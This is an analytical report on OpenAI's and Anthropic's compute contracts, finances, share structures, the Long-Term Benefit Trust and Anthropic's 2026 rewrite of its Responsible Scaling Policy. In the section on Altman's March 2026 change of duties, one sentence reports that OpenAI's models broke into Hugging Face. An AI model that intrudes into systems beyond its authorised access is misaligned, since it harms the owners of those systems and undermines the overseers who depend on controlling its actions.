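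It is less clear how much of this OpenAI owes. A Bernstein analyst added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and estimated $614 billion of spending by 2030 if every contract runs to plan. Delays or cancellations would lower the total. He expected annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, after the period that most of the published totals cover. The $1.4 trillion figure is therefore a poor measure of OpenAI's present obligations, though the company's planned spending could exceed $600 billion.

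OpenAI will need much more revenue and outside money to pay these bills. Its July presentation projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. It also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion projected in May. In November 2026, revenue was running at $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. OpenAI would struggle to afford a long pause for safety reasons unless its partners agreed to delay construction.

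### Altman's change of duties in March 2026

Altman told staff in March 2026 that he would stop directly overseeing the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. He also announced that OpenAI would close its Sora video app, which employees had complained was using too much compute. Disney abandoned a planned $1 billion investment as a result, so the shortage of chips was affecting OpenAI's products and funding as well as its safety work.

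Safety went to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, its president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post that cites The Information. Chen's main job is to make the models better, although safety was already part of it. When OpenAI gave him the title in 2025, it asked him to advance both "capability and safety", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*. Some commentary misreads the initials of his title, CRO, as chief risk officer, and so wrongly suggests that his main job is to limit risk.

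Critics see the change as a demotion for the safety team. The team used to report directly to the chief executive and now reports to Chen, who ranks below him and also runs the research teams that compete with it for chips. If a safety researcher wants compute that another team needs, or wants to delay a model that Chen's researchers have finished, Chen has to decide between two parts of his own organisation. Altman can still overrule Chen, but a safety manager would have to go over Chen's head to ask him to.

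On a more favourable reading, safety and security moved to people with more time for them. Chen works with the researchers who build the models, so he may notice a problem sooner than a chief executive who is travelling to raise money. Altman also had a conflict of interest, because he needed popular products to attract investors. The argument is weaker for security, because within days Brockman also took over OpenAI's product organisation when its head, Fidji Simo, went on medical leave (Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*). Altman may not have known about her leave when he chose Brockman, but security still went to an executive who soon had much more to do.

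It is hard to choose between these readings with confidence, because nobody has published how much time Altman spent on safety before March or how often Chen has decided against his own researchers. The board's formal powers did not change. Altman had already left the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*), and the committee can still stop a release. Safety probably lost some standing inside the company, even if the new arrangement also gave it closer daily supervision.

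The reorganisation is the clearest example among OpenAI's changes of compute taking up executive attention, because Altman gave data centres and capital as the reason for it. It is weaker evidence that compute crowded out safety, since OpenAI had never promised that its chief executive would oversee safety personally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about four months later, but no public evidence connects that incident with the reorganisation.

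### The people who run the programme

Chris Malone, the head of data centres, joined OpenAI in March 2025 after almost five years at Meta and more than a decade at Google. He left in August 2026, and OpenAI had not named a successor by 26 August. Compute Forecast connects his departure with the shift towards leasing, but found no public evidence linking it to plans for a share listing. A company that rents most of its data centres may need fewer people who can design them, but neither Malone nor OpenAI has explained why he left.

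Other executives also spend much of their time on compute. Uday Ruddarraju is OpenAI's "CTO of Compute". Brad Lightcap gave up the job of chief operating officer in 2026 to work on special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms, and reports directly to Altman. Mint reported that spending on compute had caused tension between Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Such disagreement is healthy in one respect, because a finance chief who questions the size of the orders also limits how much revenue the lab must later find. But her objections concern whether OpenAI can afford the compute, not what the safety teams lose because of the effort to get it.

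### What OpenAI asked the government for

The building programme also made OpenAI dependent on federal government decisions. In policy proposals of September 2025, OpenAI presented AI's demand for electricity as a reason to build new power plants, and a large building programme as a way to stay ahead of China (OpenAI (2025)). In October it told the White House science office that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic growth (OpenAI (2025)). It asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of the equipment.

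Nine days later, on 5 November, Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the chips. Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest and taxpayers carry much of the risk. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout of the industry. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

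Altman's distinction is consistent with the October letter, which requested guarantees for manufacturers. But the letter also requested a tax credit that would have paid part of the cost of data centres, so OpenAI did want public money for them in another form. The problem Friar had described was evident in August 2026, when the Ohio project needed a guarantor with a much stronger balance sheet than OpenAI's, and Nvidia provided the guarantee. The federal government contributed some of the land, and OpenAI thanked the Trump administration for helping to redevelop the site. A lab that needs permits, land and power on this scale has reason to avoid quarrels with whoever is in office, including over safety rules. However, there is no direct evidence that OpenAI softened a position on safety for this reason.

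### The community commitments of November 2026

By 2026 the main political obstacle to data centres was local opposition, including protests and lawsuits. The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, disrupted by such opposition in the second quarter. On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data centres, and voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit data centres. Two days later OpenAI published its National Community Compact.

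In *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, Deutscher (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, protect other customers financially if it cancels or delays a project, and cut its power use when grid demand is highest. It also promised not to ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets, and to publish building plans and noise estimates before construction. Under these commitments, each site will have its own written terms and an annual progress report.

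OpenAI wants lawmakers to require developers to pay their own electricity costs and to limit non-disclosure agreements. It also wants incentives for companies that reduce their power use at peak times. Such laws would burden OpenAI less than its rivals, since it has already promised to do these things. They might also lead some states to regulate data centres instead of banning them.

Bass (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, denied that the announcement was a reaction to the election and said the company had worked on it for months. The record supports him, since OpenAI had promised in January to cover its electricity costs and in August had offered Ohio a local compact with annual reports. Also in August, Ruddarraju (2026) wrote to the governor of Texas that AI infrastructure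 should "pay its own way". The election still made the commitments more urgent, because the new governor of Texas, where OpenAI has its flagship site, had called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. Lehane admitted that some projects might be late, and Radar Digital (2026) reported in *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expected for 2027.

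These promises are much easier to check than the 20 percent pledge. Residents of Pike County, for example, should receive a yearly report on local hiring and on water and energy use. One likely reason is that a county or state can stop a data centre, while nobody outside OpenAI has similar power over how it divides its chips.

### Why OpenAI delayed its share listing

OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 is the best evidence that it was willing to put safety ahead of capital. Altman told Fortune in September that concerns about safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported that Altman expected to be busy with safety, alignment and cooperation between the industry and governments. Days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might kill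 everyone by the end of the decade. A listing could have raised a great deal of money for compute, but it would also have brought in shareholders who might object to a costly slowdown.

But OpenAI was already considering a delay to its listing before the events that Altman cited. When it filed confidentially in June, it said that going public "may be a while" because some things were easier as a private company. The New York Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027. SpaceX's shares had recently fallen sharply after its own listing, which gave OpenAI a financial reason for caution, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*. In August Friar told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. She said it could happen sooner if business kept improving, and that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company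 flexibility (Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*).

Safety therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the market explanation does not fit perfectly either. OpenAI's sales grew faster in the third quarter, and customers liked the GPT-6 model it launched in September, so Friar's condition for an earlier listing was arguably met just as Altman ruled one out. Anthropic sold its shares in November at a price above its original range, which suggests investors were still willing to buy. OpenAI's disappointing revenue in October and November came too late to have influenced Altman's statement, though it is now a good commercial reason to wait. Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reported in December that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion from private investors, after first aiming for $30 billion or more at a higher valuation.

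The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had mostly decided to delay its listing for financial and practical reasons, and that the alarm over safety made an early listing even less attractive. Waiting also did OpenAI little harm at the time, because it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. A delay that left it short of money for chips would have been a much harder test of its priorities.

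OpenAI's orders for compute give some indication of how far those priorities changed. In September Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the leading labs needed to "pace the frontier". OpenAI signed the TensorWave contract two months later and still had about $750 billion of computing commitments in December. It could use the chips to serve customers or study safety, so the orders are not necessarily inconsistent with his statement. But OpenAI has not said that it would buy less compute if the labs agreed to slow down.

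## Anthropic's $900 billion of compute commitments and who controls the company

Anthropic went public, a step that OpenAI put off. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Its prospectus sets out what Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute, how it used the compute it had, and how voting power is divided.

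### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Tom's Hardware compiled the figures below from the version Anthropic filed on 26 October. Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leases on TPU equipment | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some already running | Only after a default |
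| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google materially breaches |
| Google and other TPU providers | Reserved TPU capacity | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Cloud rental, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon materially breaches |
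| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a material breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only if AMD materially breaches |

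The SpaceX contract is the only one here that clearly lets Anthropic leave while the supplier is still delivering. TPUs account for $401–426 billion of the total, or slightly over half. Anthropic leases many of them from Broadcom, but Google designs them, so Anthropic depends on Google more than its number of suppliers suggests.

Anthropic made most of these commitments within a year. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It has since signed about $245 billion more, a figure that includes leases.

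Customers have promised Anthropic much less than it has promised its suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that many customers have no long-term contract and can stop buying at any time, and that the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If customers left for a rival's model, Anthropic would still owe Amazon money until 2036.

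Anthropic has so far spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, because the notes became more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss was only $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic is therefore relying mostly on future revenue to meet its commitments, and it has not yet had to show that it can pay for them.

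### Why the published totals range from $518 billion to $895 billion

Reuters reported in September, citing a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). By November, Anthropic had disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion through 2045 (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*). Most of the difference comes from contracts that the first figure left out, and a smaller part from contracts that grew in the meantime.

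| What the total includes | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and AMD, as of September | | $518 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | $86 billion | $604 billion |
| Larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google by October | $53 billion | $657 billion |
| TPU capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion | $782–807 billion |
| The remainder of Anthropic's own total | $88–113 billion | $895 billion |

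The second row matches the figure of more than $600 billion that The Wall Street Journal took from a later draft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Fortune's range of $542–567 billion instead combines $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 with the reserved capacity (UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*).

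The last row is the least certain. The October filing mentioned deals without describing them, and some agreements run for as long as 20 years, whereas the latest contract in the first table ends in 2036, so long data centre leases probably explain much of the remainder. The remainder could be larger than the table suggests if Anthropic's total excludes spending it can cancel.

These figures mix minimums that Anthropic must pay, maximums that it may never reach, and estimates, so none of them is a fixed debt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* includes this caveat about the $807 billion figure. Reuters reported that about 80 percent of the $518 billion was binding, meaning that Anthropic either could not cancel it or had to pay it whether or not it used the capacity.

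### Where the compute went in the first half of 2026

Tom's Hardware estimated how Anthropic divided its compute bill for the first half of 2026, and compared it with a year earlier:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
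| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in 2025 and at most 27 percent in 2026. Anthropic says that over this period it "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It could presumably have sold more by giving customers more chips, but it spent most of the money on research and training. These figures suggest the opposite of Amodei's claim that research gets less compute when demand exceeds supply, although some of the fall in the customers' share may have come from cheaper serving.

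This is evidence against the simplest account of crowding out, in which managers reassign researchers' chips to customers. But outsiders cannot check whether safety research kept its share as Anthropic's compute grew, because the filing gives no separate figure for safety research and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute.

### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

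Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also supply it with compute, sell Claude to their cloud customers, and build competing models. Anthropic told investors that the incentives this creates "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it could suffer if a supplier cut off its compute or raised the price.

Google has the clearest conflict. It owned about 14 percent of Anthropic before the listing, according to Parameter, and Anthropic pays it for TPUs, so Google gains when Claude sells well. But it also loses customers to Claude, and when TPUs are scarce it has to choose between Anthropic and its own Gemini models. Anthropic says that the big cloud companies increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. This has pushed Anthropic towards other suppliers and raised its costs.

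Anthropic also spent about 19 percent of its revenue, or roughly $3.1 billion, on partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026. This was more than it spent on serving its customers. The cloud companies collect part of the partner fees.

Some suppliers have also lent Anthropic money on terms that depend on its growth. Broadcom's notes for chip rent normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. Broadcom would then receive $100 of shares for every $85 of debt, at the other shareholders' expense. A board that chose slower growth for safety reasons could trigger these terms even if nobody at Broadcom objected.

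Broadcom has taken on risk in return. Under a $63 billion deal of 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, so it has a strong interest in Anthropic's survival, much as Nvidia has in OpenAI's.

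Anthropic says that raising money through the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of finance. A lab with its own cash does not have to take a chipmaker's loan along with the chips. But selling shares to the public brings in new owners, and Anthropic designed its share structure largely to limit what they can do.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

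| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, with 49.9 percent of the general vote in all | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders control | 50.1 percent of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees who are not founders | Limited matters only | No |
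| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The Class F share decides most shareholder votes, including those to fill the board seats that the Trust does not control. The seven founders choose by majority how to vote it, so any four of them can control the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Each founder's own Class A shares carry another 1.6 percent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they have about 61 percent. The Los Angeles Times reports that the arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company.

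If Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain a vote. Until then, neither company can use them to block a decision. Microsoft had a much stronger position at OpenAI, where it could veto a change of structure.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' shares would break ties on some issues. According to thezvi, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The votes disappear when the Class F share does.

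### How far the Trust's power reaches

The Trust nominally chooses a majority of Anthropic's seven directors, but it needs consent to fill the deciding seat. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, explains that the Trust elects three directors on its own and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

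Suppose the trustees decided that Anthropic should stop training a model and Dario Amodei refused. They could not dismiss him or order him to stop. They could replace their own three directors with people who agreed with them, but they would need a fourth vote on the board. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the Trust would lose by four votes to three and could not remove that director without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat were empty, the board could split evenly, and Amodei would stay in his job.

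Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee of independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The Trust's formal power over the board has thus helped a founder gain a say over the seat that the Trust needs for its majority.

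Even if the Trust wins a board vote, the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to thezvi. Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust's role, according to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June. Critics had worried about such a provision for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, had argued that the unpublished rules might leave the Trust with no real power. The trustees now face less risk from outside investors and more from the people whose decisions they are supposed to check.

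One argument for giving employees this role is that they might refuse to help the founders overrule a reasonable decision. Many joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and those who have pledged their shares to charity have less to gain personally from a higher share price. But employees would also know and like the chief executive whom the Trust wanted to remove. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision without a formal vote by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they also have a vote.

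The Trust was slow to gain a board majority. An earlier charter gave it one eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or by May 2027 at the latest (*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*). The company had raised far more than that well before April 2026, when it announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the Trust really elects a majority as promised.

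The people the Trust has chosen matter as much as the rules. Vas Narasimhan, whose appointment created the majority, runs the drug company Novartis. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In thezvi's assessment, the Trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its published appointments give little reason to disagree, though these are experienced people and a company worth $1.5 trillion needs directors who understand finance and government.

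### Protection from shareholders, but not from suppliers

The structure protects the board from public shareholders, who cannot elect a majority of its members, outvote the founders or force a sale of the company. Anthropic warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

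Investors can still sell their shares, and a fall in the share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares, so the board will have some reason to care about the price. But directors who accept a lower price can keep their jobs, which is not true at most listed companies. The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens but does not remove their financial motive.

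Suppliers have no votes either, so they cannot choose directors as Microsoft helped to do at OpenAI. Their influence comes from contracts, which the share structure does not change. Even if the Trust had nominated every director, Anthropic would owe Amazon and Google the same minimum payments, depend on the same companies for its next chips, and pay Broadcom the higher interest rate if revenue fell short. Firm contracts also protect Anthropic, because they make it harder for suppliers to take the chips back. For example, neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel their leases unless the other defaults.

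Compute probably contributed to this change in governance. Anthropic needed so much capital that a public listing became attractive, and it created the Class F share to list without giving public investors control. But the need for capital does not explain why the founders got that control, since Anthropic could have given the deciding vote to the Trust, which already existed to protect the mission. The founders' preference for running their own company is at least as good an explanation as compute. Founders of technology companies often keep control when they list, and Business Standard compared the arrangement with the one at the data company Palantir.

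### What a three-month pause would cost

The contracts matter most for safety if Anthropic ever wants to pause. About $70 billion of its commitments falls due within 12 months, while revenue in October was running at about $81 billion a year. During a three-month pause, Anthropic would still owe about $17.5 billion. It would owe that money anyway, so the cost of pausing depends on what it loses while the chips are idle.

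If Anthropic stopped only research and training, customers could keep using Claude and would pay about $20 billion over the three months. If it divided its compute as it did in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of the $17.5 billion it would owe for compute, or $11.6 billion, would go to idle chips. If it also stopped serving customers, it would lose the $20 billion and still owe the $17.5 billion.

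Anthropic could afford either for three months. At the end of September, before it received anything from the listing, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than eight times the $17.5 billion. Cancelling the SpaceX contract would save almost nothing in a pause this short, because the notice period is 90 days.

A research pause might cost even less than this, because Anthropic could use its research chips to serve customers, who want more capacity than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. New customers would presumably pay less than existing ones, but even at a fifth of that rate, the chips would earn $1.37 for every dollar they cost, before partner fees. A short research pause could then raise Anthropic's income for the quarter.

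This is a good reply to the claim that take-or-pay contracts make a pause unaffordable, but it assumes that the model on sale is safe. If Anthropic paused because it had found a serious danger in that model, it could not pay for the contracts by selling more of it. The reply also gets weaker the longer a pause lasts, because customers without long-term contracts can move to a rival once its models are better. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it expects to fall behind unless it uses Claude to help build the next Claude. A research pause would interrupt that work.

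Anthropic's compute bill will also grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, or about $26 billion a quarter, once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is more than Anthropic's quarterly revenue at October's rate. If revenue has not grown by then, Anthropic will lose money even without a pause, and a long halt in serving could also leave it owing 13 percent interest on Broadcom's notes when it had the least income to pay it.

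## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Anthropic could probably afford to pause for three months, but it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to stop training more capable models until it had suitable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with one that depends on what its competitors do.

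### What the earlier policy required

Anthropic first made the promise in the original version of the policy, from September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. The last version to contain it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect in May 2025. That version matched dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard. That meant protecting the model against misuse by customers and against theft by criminals and most other hackers, though not by states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

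If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it had none, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete it. It also promised not to train anything equally capable in the meantime: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The policy did not limit how long a pause could last.

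However, Anthropic kept considerable discretion. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

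### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
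| Goals for future safeguards | Requirements, largely undefined above ASL-3 | A public "roadmap" of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, but the board and the Trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks |
| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
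| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same argument. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

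Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. The second situation can't arise if even one competitor at the frontier is careless. Anthropic has made no promise to stop in the most likely case, where several labs are close together and at least one takes few precautions.

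The new policy is stricter in other ways. The 2025 version only required Anthropic to consult the Trust or inform it of decisions. The 2026 version lets the Trust block a decision to go ahead if that decision relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are just as dangerous. But the board can still rewrite the policy after only consulting the Trust, which weakens this veto. In February 2026, directors chosen by the Trust were not yet a majority of the board. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and the July version still has the appendix on competitors.

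### Why Anthropic said it changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic had also met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The company gave three reasons for abandoning the old approach at higher levels.

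- It could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
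- A single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. The research institute RAND had described a level of security, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic gives competition more weight. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

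Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped develop the idea of such policies, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped that company policies would become a minimum standard for regulation, or the best available substitute if governments did not act. He and his colleagues may well have intended this, but Anthropic plainly told the public in its 2025 policy that it would pause.

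Of the three reasons for the change, the lack of regulation is the strongest, since Anthropic had counted on governments to help with the hardest safeguards. But a company's own promise to pause also matters more without regulation. Uncertainty about thresholds is a weaker reason, because Anthropic had until then applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, and it could have kept doing so. The RAND example is also weaker, because it is more demanding than Anthropic's own recommendations, which call for roughly the next level down, SL4, even for AI that could greatly speed up AI research.

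### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summed up the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if another company does so first. A LessWrong post with the same main title objected that the new policy has no step that must be passed before a release. Its writer also feared that a company that has not committed to being able to pause will not prepare to do so. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued, in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as fraud committed with Claude.

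The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a short statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance, while racing to build it first. It also accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and said it had "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

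At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* later put the number at more than 1,000. Mint reported that the signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and that the organisers linked the charge about pledges to the February revision. Some signers want AI to develop faster, and one, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, so the signers probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

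The Center for AI Safety also suggested that safety organisations had rarely criticised Anthropic before because researchers may fear that doing so would harm their grants or careers. It said Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and provide nearly all its funding.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei had answered many of the same charges a month earlier, when AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of criticisms that included the February change and $500 billion of compute deals. In his reply, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that a safety-minded company influences the industry far more from the frontier. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic business, including filters against biological misuse that are strict enough to frustrate ordinary biologists, support for California's AI safety law, and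 a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. According to thezvi's summary, he defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, called the compute deals ordinary business, and accepted that the company had handled some other matters badly.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety when it chooses to, but it does not answer the criticism that the February change removed an obligation to stop when Anthropic would have the most to lose by stopping. In September, Anthropic responded to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned with a public warning, by pointing to its "responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development", in the words of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. By then the policy required a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

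### What Anthropic proposes and what it does alone

Since the change, Anthropic has argued for rules that would slow every lab at once. In June 2026 it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The same month, Amodei argued in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to block a model's release. In September he called for an industry-wide slowdown in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

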